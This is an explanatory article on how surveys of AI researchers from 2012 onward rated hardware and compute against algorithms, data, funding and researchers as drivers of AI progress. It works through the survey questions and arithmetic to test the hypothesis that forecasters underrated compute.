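# How AI researchers in surveys rated hardware and compute as drivers of progress

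## What the surveys were trying to measure

Since 2012 several research groups have asked people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) what drives progress in their field, and how much of it they credit to computing power rather than to better algorithms, more data, more money or more researchers. The answers bear on why deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, advanced faster than many forecasters expected. One proposed reason is that forecasters gave too little weight to compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running an AI system.

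A 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests) gives an idea of the size of the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that, on four AI questions, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts 24.6%. Later forecasts came closer on some measures. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people gave a median forecast of 40% for the score on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same people expected three leading AI companies to reach 16 billion dollars in annualised revenue, but the figure was 30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in that survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026)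 that forecasts from January 2026 about software engineering already looked much too conservative with ten months of the year left.

Compute neglect is the hypothesis that forecasters underestimated AI progress because they gave too little weight to growth in training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model) and in spending on it. The complaint behind it is older than deep learning. The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that many ideas of how to reach AI left out processing power, which he considered essential. He estimated that the computers of the day fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of about a million, and argued that this gap distorted research and was one reason for its disappointing progress. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, offered an explanation for why researchers neglect compute.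 Available computation hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers improve their systems by building in human knowledge. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that exploit it win. Sutton's evidence is a handful of histories, including those of chess, Go and speech recognition. It concerns what researchers did, and the surveys can help show whether they would also have played down compute if asked.

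### Inputs that overlap

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) names three factors behind AI progress: algorithms, data and compute. It adds that progress could also reasonably be viewed in terms of money, because that is what top decision-makers control. Questionnaires tend to list researchers and funding alongside these three. Algorithmic progress means any improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, or do something that was impossible before. Data means the text, images or other examples a model learns from.

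Some of these five factors contribute to others. Funding pays for both chips and people: *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. Researchers contribute largely by finding better algorithms. Speeding up one part of this process speeds up overall progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an estimate that AI tools that make engineering 1.6 times as fast make AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to algorithms, and algorithms are one component of progress.

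Compute also helps researchers improve algorithms, because they need chips to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Moravec argued in 1976 that more processing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by trying them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that did not directly yield a public product.

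Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, push this dependence to its limit. They write the rate of algorithmic progress as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $E$ is compute for experiments, $\beta$ captures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ captures how much extra experiments help. After a while the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. Halve the growth of experimental compute and algorithmic progress halves too, so that all the credit for better algorithms traces back to compute. That result comes from assuming that compute is the only bottleneck on research, and Whitfill and colleagues say openly that others may contest the assumption. If researchers' labour matters as well, compute earns only part of the credit.

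How large a part compute plays in AI progress is unknown. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains two estimates of how easily research labour can replace research compute. They are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but in a version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour is of almost no use without extra compute. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on the same trade-off, asking whether progress would speed up if a few researchers got supercomputers and everyone else lost their jobs.

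Answers to a questionnaire that lists "compute" and "algorithms" separately are harder to interpret than they look. Two researchers may agree that a new method came from thousands of trial runs on expensive chips, yet one may credit compute and the other algorithms. A low score for compute can therefore reflect how a respondent classifies such advances.

### Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets

Training compute can grow because hardware gets cheaper or because developers spend more. Hardware price-performance is the amount of calculation that a dollar of hardware buys. In an invented example, a developer spends $1 million on a training run when a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, so the run uses 10²⁴ operations. Some years later, a dollar buys twice as many operations and the developer spends $10 million, so the new run uses 2 × 10²⁵. This is twenty times as many as before, with a factor of two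 from cheaper hardware and a factor of ten from the larger budget.

A survey question about hardware prices therefore covers only the factor of two, while a question about "more compute" covers the full factor of twenty if the respondent reads it that way. The distinction also matters for the compute neglect hypothesis, which covers budgets as well as the steadily falling cost of computation on which Sutton's argument rests. A researcher who followed chip prices closely could still have missed a rapid rise in spending.

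These categories overlap in practice. Hernandez and Brown divide the growth in training compute into Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, and the rest, which they label spending and parallelisation. They join those two because a developer who wants to finish a run in a fixed time is limited both by how many chips the budget covers and by how many chips can work productively on one problem. The second limit is scientific and rises with better methods, so some of what looks like bigger budgets depended on earlier research. A developer can also increase training compute by moving chips from other work to the main training run, or by leaving them running longer.

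### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware, budgets and algorithms into a single measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. The developer above increased its training compute 20-fold. If new algorithms also need only a third as many operations to reach the same performance, its effective compute has grown 60-fold (20 × 3).

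Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms. The larger budget then accounts for about 56% of the 60-fold gain, better algorithms for 27% and cheaper hardware for 17%. Algorithms therefore look more important than compute if "compute" means only cheaper chips, but much less important if it also includes spending.

The evaluation organisation METR defines the comparison between two models more strictly. It is the factor by which a team would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the algorithms available when the earlier one appeared, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Nobody runs that experiment at the frontier, so the number is always an estimate, and it depends on what counts as matching. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any definition must first fix a measure of performance. A common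 choice is loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text. But loss on raw text leaves out gains from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) observes this about reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Credit for progress is hard to divide between algorithms and compute because some algorithms pay off mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of a network for each input, might save a factor of 1.1 on a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 on a run of 10²⁵. Most of the gain needs both the idea and the large run, and no formula settles how to divide the credit between them. Because gains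 can depend on scale, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single efficiency multiplier with a function of the compute used.

The other difficulty is that the usual efficiency figures understate the whole contribution of algorithms. Efficiency studies usually start when a system first reaches a level of performance, so they leave out whatever made that level reachable. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an older game-playing program, DQN, to the strength of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more.

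### Four kinds of question

Survey teams have asked about compute in four different ways, and the answers are not interchangeable.

A retrospective rating is a judgment of how much an input mattered in the past. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked US researchers how strongly they agreed that AI progress over the past decade resulted from more compute. They asked the same about algorithms, data, researchers and support for AI projects, and respondents could agree strongly with all five.

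A counterfactual question concerns how much less progress there would have been without an input, or with less of it. The main example is in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its sensitivity question asks how much less AI progress there would have been had one input grown by about half as much. This is more exact than a rating, but it has two problems. First, if progress needs both chips and good methods, taking away either would have stopped it, so a respondent can truthfully attribute all of the progress to each, and the shares need not add up to 100%. Second, the respondent has to decide what else would have changed. Economists measure the effect of an input by holding the other inputs fixed. In the example above, a developer who faced the old hardware price with a fixed budget of 10 million dollars would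 have had half the compute, but one who could raise the budget to 20 million would have had the same compute for twice the money.

A prospective rating is a judgment of how much an input will matter. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents about the same five items again, this time for the next decade. Earlier survey teams looked further ahead and asked what would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that performs at human level across different kinds of work, or how much faster progress would be with unlimited compute.

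The last kind concerns sufficiency: whether more compute, with methods much as they are, would be enough to produce human-level AI.

Imagine a researcher who built translation systems through the 2010s. She says compute mattered "a great deal", because every jump in quality came with a larger training run. She thinks there would have been perhaps a fifth less progress if hardware prices had fallen half as fast, since her employer would have spent more to compensate. She expects compute to matter somewhat less in the next decade, because budgets cannot keep growing at the same rate. She answers "no" when asked whether more compute will be enough for human-level AI, because she thinks present models lack a good way to learn from a few examples and doubts that size alone will supply one. She could be wrong on every point, but her answers are consistent, because methods improved alongside compute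 in the 2010s and her "no" is about a future in which only compute grows.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could get there with good enough programs, a belief that Moravec remembered in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) as the orthodoxy of the time. Yet McCarthy granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. If a survey had asked him only whether more compute was sufficient, he would have answered "no", and the survey would have missed this concession.

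### Three ways to discount compute

Saying that researchers "discounted" compute can mean that they underrated its past role, underrated its future role, or underestimated how fast it would grow. Retrospective ratings and the sensitivity question address the past role, and can be compared with measurements of what compute and algorithms contributed. Prospective ratings address the future role, but cannot be checked until the period they cover has passed. Neither kind of rating shows how much growth in compute a respondent expected.

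That omission is serious because misjudging how much compute matters and misjudging how fast it will grow can produce similarly bad forecasts. Suppose a test score rises by five points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If compute grows a thousandfold, the score rises by 15. One forecaster knows the five-point rule but expects only tenfold growth, and so predicts a rise of 5. Another expects the thousandfold growth but thinks each tenfold increase adds only two points, and so predicts a rise of 6. An importance rating could reveal the second forecaster's mistake but not the first's, because the first was right about how much compute matters.

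Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, and found that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated progress on compute. This result is compatible with compute neglect, because forecasters can be too optimistic about hardware prices and still fail to foresee how much companies will spend on training runs. The compute questions covered measures such as how much computation a dollar buys on the best graphics chips and the combined power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, many of which do little AI work.

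A forecast could also be wrong despite careful attention to compute. Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when AI developers would have enough effective compute for human-level AI, with a central date in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but its date now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed.

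## Two early surveys: Müller and Bostrom in 2012–13, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2018

Before 2012, pollsters who surveyed AI researchers about the long-term future mostly asked for dates. In 1972 Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained until computers showed intelligence at adult human level, and later pollsters asked much the same thing. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, review these polls and add their own from 2012 and 2013. Before asking for dates, they asked what would get the field to human-level intelligence, and offered faster computing hardware as one of the answers.

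### Seventeen boxes to tick

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as one that could do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They wanted a definition based on behaviour and a new term not already tied to a particular camp. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing HLMI, and respondents could select any number of entries from a list of 17.

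They sent the questionnaire to four groups:

| Group | Who they were | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
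| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

About two thirds of the replies came from the first two groups, both of which were unusual. Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as mostly theorists who do no technical work and often doubt claims of easy progress. They say the AGI participants mostly do technical work and think the field should return to building general intelligence. Only 29 replies came from the most cited authors. Across all four groups, 107 respondents gave computer science as their home discipline, 20 gave philosophy, and 14 gave psychology or cognitive science. A few people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each.

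People who thought the subject was confused may have chosen not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether such skeptics had stayed away.

These are the shares of respondents who ticked each entry, with the number of people that each share implies:

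| Entry | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 81 |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 71 |
| Algorithms drawn from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 71 |
| Neural networks | 39.6% | 67 |
| **Faster computing hardware** | **37.3%** | **63** |
| Large datasets | 35.5% | 60 |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | 59 |
| Other methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% | 55 |
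| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 49 |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 49 |
| Other methods that at least one researcher knows | 23.7% | 40 |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 36 |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | 35 |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% | 30 |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | 23 |
| Robotics | 4.1% | 7 |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | unclear |

Hardware came fifth. Nearly all the percentages fit a total of 169 answers, so they can be converted back into numbers of people. (The figure for Bayesian nets matches no whole number of people out of 169 or 170, and may be a misprint.) The gap between hardware and data is three people, and the gap between hardware and neural networks is four. The respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers, but even in a random sample of 169, each of these shares would have a margin of error of about seven percentage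 points either way. Cognitive science has a real lead over hardware among these respondents, but the order of the next few entries means very little.

The only significant difference Müller and Bostrom found between the groups was over whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. Among the AGI participants, 46% ticked it, while none of the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom published no separate figures for hardware. They also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave for HLMI. A correlation should have appeared if the people who ticked hardware had expected HLMI much sooner than the rest.

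### What a list of ticks can count

Because respondents could tick every option that applied, the results show how many chose each input but not how much they thought it mattered. Someone who believed that faster chips would account for nearly all progress ticked the same box as someone who believed they would help a little. The question asked what might contribute "the most", which should have discouraged people from ticking minor inputs, but the shares in the table add up to more than 470%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five entries. Some presumably ticked only their favourite, and others everything they thought promising.

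An unticked box is even harder to interpret than a ticked one. The 63% who did not tick faster hardware did not necessarily think it unimportant. Some may have thought it important but less so than the entries they chose. Others may have left it out because the question was about research approaches, and hardware is not one. Others may have taken it for granted, since anyone who expected HLMI to come from large neural networks or an emulated brain was already counting on a lot of computation. Respondents who expected developers to have bigger budgets and buy far more of the existing chips also had no box to tick for that.

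There is some evidence that respondents chose their answers loosely. About 30 chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but in the next question, which allowed "never" as an answer, only seven people said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. So at least 23 of those who chose "No method" did not rule out a 50% chance of HLMI. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough.

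The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides each input. The list had one entry for hardware and one for data, but it had about seven for particular kinds of algorithm, from neural networks to swarm intelligence, and none for algorithms in general. Suppose that ten researchers all think better algorithms are essential, and that four of them tick neural networks, three logic-based systems and three evolutionary algorithms. If five of the ten also tick hardware, hardware tops the list with 50%, ahead of neural networks with 40%, even though a single entry for "better algorithms" would have received 100%. The published table has only the totals for each entry, so the share of people in the real survey who ticked at least one kind of algorithm could be anything from 42% to nearly everyone.

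Gelles and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, summarised the survey's result as some algorithmic approaches ranking highest, followed by computation and then data. This is nearly right. The top entry, cognitive science, is a field of study rather than a kind of algorithm, but the next three are algorithmic, and hardware and data come after them in that order. The word "some" is important, though, because evolutionary algorithms, logic-based systems, swarm intelligence and Bayesian nets all finished below data. Shortening the summary to "algorithms, then compute, then data" turns it into a ranking of three inputs, which Müller and Bostrom never asked for, and hides that compute finished ahead of data by three respondents.

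Müller and Bostrom called the list "an eclectic mix drawn from many sources" and said that the particular options did not matter much. They included it mainly to get respondents to think about what HLMI would involve before naming a year.

### Unlimited compute for everyone

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked about compute directly in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a survey of people at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were mainstream meetings in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The third was a gathering in Prague on human-level AI. The team picked attendees at random and collected 406 email addresses, 286 in Stockholm and 120 in Prague. Of these people, 164 (40%) completed the survey, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. This sample is much more typical of the field than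 Müller and Bostrom's, although it too includes only people who go to conferences and agree to answer questions.

Most of the questionnaire was about when AI systems would be able to do various percentages of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years. The last page was about compute and opened with a chart that OpenAI had published that year, in which the compute used to train milestone AI systems doubled every 3.5 months over six years. Respondents gave the probability that this trend would continue for five years and for ten. They then estimated how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited compute.

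Respondents answered on a scale of percentage increases, and 51.2% (consistent with 84 of 164 people) chose an increase of 100% or more. The median respondent therefore thought that unlimited compute would at least double the pace. Gruetzemacher and colleagues show the rest of the distribution only in a chart. Gelles and colleagues later reported that a majority had predicted an increase of 50% or more, which is correct but understates the result.

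Whether a doubling is a lot depends on what one thinks is holding research back. Take an invented project that lasts twelve months, of which the researcher spends six waiting for computers to finish training runs and six thinking and writing code. Unlimited compute removes the waiting. The project now takes six months, and progress is 100% faster. More generally, if a fraction $w$ of the time goes on waiting for compute, removing the wait speeds up progress by

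$$\frac{1}{1-w}-1=\frac{w}{1-w}$$

An answer of 50% then corresponds to a third of the time spent waiting, and an answer of 100% to half. On this reading, most practitioners in 2018 thought compute accounted for at least half of what was slowing AI down. They were far from thinking it was the only obstacle, unless many of them chose answers much higher than 100%.

The example covers only faster work on existing projects. With unlimited compute, researchers would also try things that were impractical before, such as searching blindly through enormous numbers of possible programs. Some respondents may have had this in mind, while others probably took "unlimited" to mean "as much as I could use". People who agreed about everything else could therefore have given very different answers.

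An answer about unlimited compute is also a poor guide to the effect of a realistic increase. If computers became twice as fast, the researcher in the example would wait three months instead of six and finish in nine, a 33% gain in speed. One advantage of the question over Müller and Bostrom's "faster computing hardware" is that it covers extra compute from both cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

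But the answers can't be used to rank compute against other inputs because, as Gelles and colleagues point out, there was no comparable question about data or talent. In the invented project, the researcher's own work takes up the other six months. Unlimited, instantly productive colleagues would remove those months and also speed up progress by 100%. The same person could therefore honestly give the same answer for compute and for talent, and a reader who saw only the compute answer would think compute mattered most. The sensitivity question in ESPAI avoids this problem by asking about several inputs in the same form.

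The chart also makes the answers harder to interpret, because it showed respondents AI milestones climbing steeply with compute just before they judged how much compute mattered. Some of them would probably have given a lower figure without it. They had given their dates for automation on earlier pages, so the chart could not have influenced those.

### Expecting the trend to go on

The answers about the trend itself bear on a different part of the compute neglect hypothesis, which is whether people foresaw how much compute would grow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the individual forecasts into a probability of more than 75% that the trend, a doubling every 3.5 months, would continue for ten years. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of about eleven in one year and about 20 billion in ten.

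Training compute has grown quickly since 2018, but much more slowly than that. If their answers are taken literally, these practitioners overestimated its growth, as the forecasters in Prieto's analysis did with hardware. But probably few of them worked out the factor of 20 billion, and someone who expected compute to keep growing may have given a high probability without meaning that the doubling time would stay at 3.5 months. The chart also made the trend hard to overlook. They might still have neglected it a few pages earlier, when they were estimating when AI would take over most human tasks and nothing prompted them to think about compute.

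*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version, lists among its highlights the claim that the forecasts of compute's impact make extreme labour displacement plausible within the decade. The compute answers alone give only modest support for this. If progress ran twice as fast, a forecast of 25 years would shrink to about twelve and a half, still more than a decade, and the doubling came from a scenario with unlimited compute. The date forecasts give better support, since the median respondent already gave a one-in-ten chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks within ten years.

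### Opinion before large language models

Support for compute may well have risen between the two surveys, but it can't be inferred from their figures of 37% in 2012–13 and 51% in 2018, which measure different things. The first is the share of respondents who put hardware among several top contributors, and the second is the share who expected unlimited compute to at least double the pace of progress. The samples also differ. Both teams recruited at the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, which in 2018 was part of the Prague meeting, but neither published separate compute figures for those attendees.

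Müller and Bostrom's table suggests where researchers thought the difficulty lay in 2012–13. Respondents chose the study of minds most often, and algorithms taken from neuroscience tied for second place. This fits a vote that Müller and Bostrom report from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where only 5 of 89 people said that science already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Almost a third of the 2012–13 respondents ticked methods that were still completely unknown, nearly as many as ticked faster hardware, so many people in the field evidently expected to need one or more discoveries.

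Researchers could hold that expectation and still value compute highly, as McCarthy did in 1976, and the 2018 answers suggest that many did value it highly. These surveys are evidence against compute neglect if the term means that researchers before large language models thought hardware hardly mattered. A milder version, that they knew compute mattered but underrated it relative to better algorithms, is harder to test because it requires a survey that asks the same people about both in the same words.

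## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI: how much less progress with dearer hardware?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked, in similar words for hardware, algorithms, training data, funding and researchers, how much less progress there would have been with about half as much of each. In 2016 the median answers for hardware and algorithms tied at 50%, and in 2022 and 2023 hardware came first. These answers suggest that researchers thought cheap hardware mattered at least as much as better algorithms, but part of the reason is that the question describes a much deeper cut for some inputs than for others.

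### Four waves of conference authors

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, emails the survey to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves:

| Wave | Where respondents had published | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences | 352 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
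| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, three other conferences and a journal | 2,778 |
| 2024 | Top AI venues | 1,580 |

The hardware figures below come from the first three waves. The respondents are working researchers with recent papers, whereas Müller and Bostrom's included many philosophers and enthusiasts for general intelligence. Most people invited did not answer. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 17% of about 4,271 people invited responded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15% response rate from 18,459 working email addresses. For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts first tested the invitation on two groups of about 1,000 people, offering only one of them $50. The paid group responded much more often, so AI Impacts offered everyone the money.

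*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports on the 2023 wave and has two versions, a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and a later journal article (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). For the journal version, the team looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. The team found that most such traits had no significant link with beliefs about human-level AI, but did not check for links with answers to the sensitivity question. Researchers at companies often have more computing power than academics do, and they might well answer differently about hardware.

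ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which refers to "most human professions". AI Impacts changed the definition partly because it feared people had taken the older one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2060 in the 2022 wave and 2047 in the 2023 wave.

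### The question in five parts

The sensitivity question opened with a warning that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise concept, and asked people to think of progress "as you naturally conceive of it". Each respondent then got three of five parts, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording, including the worked examples that showed people how to answer:

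| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much over the past decade, such as 500 researchers of the same quality where there were really 1,000 | 50 if progress is proportional to the number of researchers; otherwise perhaps 20 |
| Hardware cost | A fall by a factor of 5 over the last ten years, where the real fall was a factor of 20 | 75 if progress is proportional to 1/cost; otherwise perhaps 20 |
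| Training data | Half as much effort over the past decade to make datasets larger and more available | 20 |
| Funding | Half as much in universities and industry, such as $10 million a year for a lab that really had $20 million | 20 |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms over the past decade, with new insights perhaps half as frequent | 20 |

By 2022 AI Impacts had changed "the last 10 years" in the hardware part to "the last n years", but had kept the factors of 20 and 5. The 2023 survey did the same. Grace and colleagues explain the odd phrase as a way of matching previous surveys, but it matches only the 2022 survey, not the 2016 one. Perhaps AI Impacts no longer wanted to state that prices had fallen 20-fold in exactly ten years. Respondents now had to supply the number of years themselves or ignore it. Someone who thought a 20-fold fall had taken fifteen years would have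 given a percentage of fifteen years' progress for hardware, but of ten years' progress for the other parts.

These are the results:

| Input | 2016 median loss (number of answers) | 2022 median loss | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% (71) | 25% | One of the two smallest |
| Hardware cost | 50% (64) | 60% | Largest |
| Training data | 40% (71) | 50% | In between |
| Funding | 40% (68) | 35% | In between |
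| Algorithms | 50% (59) | 50% | One of the two smallest |

The 2023 order comes from a chart in the preprint by Grace and colleagues. They also report that respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and that opinions about each varied widely.

The 2016 figures are quite uncertain. There were 333 answers, which would be three each from 111 people, or about a third of the respondents. If answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a median based on 64 of them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain the gap between hardware and data or funding in 2016, and the rise in the hardware figure from 50 to 60 by 2022. The 20-point gap between researcher effort and hardware is harder to explain by chance.

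Someone who receives three of the five parts at random has a 30% chance of getting both hardware and algorithms, so only about 33 people in 2016 would have given a figure for both. The medians therefore come from two overlapping groups and are weak evidence of how individual researchers ranked the two inputs.

### What a believer in compute would answer

To judge whether 50% or 60% is a lot, it helps to know what someone would answer if they thought only cheap hardware mattered. Their answer would depend on how they think progress changes with hardware prices.

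A common view is that each doubling of compute brings about the same amount of progress, so that progress follows the logarithm of compute. If budgets stay fixed, compute grows in step with hardware price-performance, which rises by a factor of 20 in reality and 5 in the hypothetical case. The share of progress that remains is

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 20} = \frac{1.61}{3.00} \approx 0.54$$

and the right answer is a loss of 46%. The question describes the smaller fall as "around half as far on a log scale", so someone with this view might well have skipped the calculation and written 50.

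Anyone who thinks other factors also contributed should give a lower answer. Suppose that bigger budgets and better algorithms together also multiplied effective compute by 20, so that it grew 400-fold in total. With more expensive hardware, it would have grown 100-fold. On a log scale, that is 77% of the progress, a loss of 23%. The loss would rise towards 46% if algorithms also improved more slowly, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, because researchers could afford fewer experiments.

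So the median answers, 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022, are at or above the 46% that someone would give if they used the logarithm and attributed all progress to hardware. The 2016 median could be 46% rounded up, but the 2022 median needs another explanation.

Progress may have sped up over the decade. If hardware prices fell at a steady rate, they had fallen by a factor of 5 after about 5.4 years, so with more expensive hardware the field would have ended the decade with the prices it really had 4.6 years earlier. If hardware were all that mattered, the field would have lost the progress made in the decade's last 4.6 years, which is 46% of the total if progress was steady and more if it accelerated. For a decade ending in 2016, those years begin around the start of 2012, shortly before deep learning took off in image recognition. For one ending in mid-2022, they begin around the end of 2017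 and include the rise of large language models.

Many respondents did think progress had accelerated. In another part of the survey, AI Impacts asked whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. No more than 18% chose the first half in any of those years.

The same idea can be written as a formula. Suppose the level of AI capability rises as some power $\alpha$ of what a dollar of hardware buys, so that a higher $\alpha$ means faster acceleration. If a dollar buys one unit at the start, the loss is

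$$L(\alpha) = 1-\frac{5^{\alpha}-1}{20^{\alpha}-1}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the logarithmic case, with a loss of 46%. A power of 0.1 gives 50%, and a cube root gives 59%. If capability is proportional to what a dollar buys, the loss is 79%. The survey's example gives 75% for this case because it compares the two end points and leaves out the starting level. A median of 60% therefore doesn't require strange beliefs about compute. It corresponds to the view that cheap hardware drove all the progress and that progress accelerated moderately.

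But hardly any respondents can have held exactly that view, because they also said there would have been much less progress with fewer new algorithms or less work on data.

### Losses that add up to 210%

Respondents judged each loss separately, so the five medians are not shares of a total and can add up to more than 100%. They add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022.

Losses add up to more than 100% whenever inputs multiply each other. Suppose progress is the number of chips times the number of ideas. Halving the chips loses 50% of progress, and so does halving the ideas. Halving both loses 75%. With five inputs, if $L_i$ is the loss from cutting input $i$ alone, the fraction of progress left after cutting all of them is

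$$(1-L_1)(1-L_2)(1-L_3)(1-L_4)(1-L_5)$$

For the 2016 medians this is

$$0.70\times0.50\times0.60\times0.60\times0.50\approx 0.063$$

so about 6% of the decade's progress would have remained. The 2022 medians leave about 5%. These are possible numbers, and they describe a field in which each input is worth much less without the others.

Multiplying the medians for all five inputs probably gives figures that are too low, because the inputs overlap and some losses are counted twice. Multiplying only those for hardware, data and algorithms, without funding and researcher effort, leaves 15% of the progress with the 2016 medians and 10% with the 2022 medians.

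Even those figures are hard to reconcile with a simple effective-compute view, in which progress is the sum of the logarithms of hardware price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency. On that view, roughly halving the growth of all three logarithms would remove about half of all progress, so the answers for hardware and algorithms could total at most about 50%, minus spending's share. But the medians for those two inputs add up to 100% in 2016 and 110% in 2022.

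There are several possible explanations. Respondents may have thought that new algorithms and cheaper chips were each useless without the other, which is a reasonable view of deep learning. They may have been thinking about striking new abilities, some of which would not have appeared at all if either input had been scarcer. Or each respondent may have considered one part at a time, pictured everything that depended on that input, and not checked whether their answers were consistent. The medians can't distinguish between these explanations.

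The multiplicative model gives each factor a share equal to its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the product. Hardware then gets about 25% of the total in 2016 and 30% in 2022, while algorithms get 25% and 23%. These shares depend on the assumption that the five cuts were equally deep.

### Cuts of different depths

Each of the five cuts takes away about half of something, but the things being halved are different in kind, and this favours hardware in the comparison.

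Under the hardware part, prices start out the same as in reality and then fall more slowly. A lab with a fixed budget can buy half as much computation as it really could halfway through the decade, and only a quarter as much by the end. Under the funding part, the lab has half the money throughout, so at the end it can still buy half as much. Someone who judges progress by the best systems at the end of the decade is therefore comparing a fourfold cut in compute with a twofold cut.

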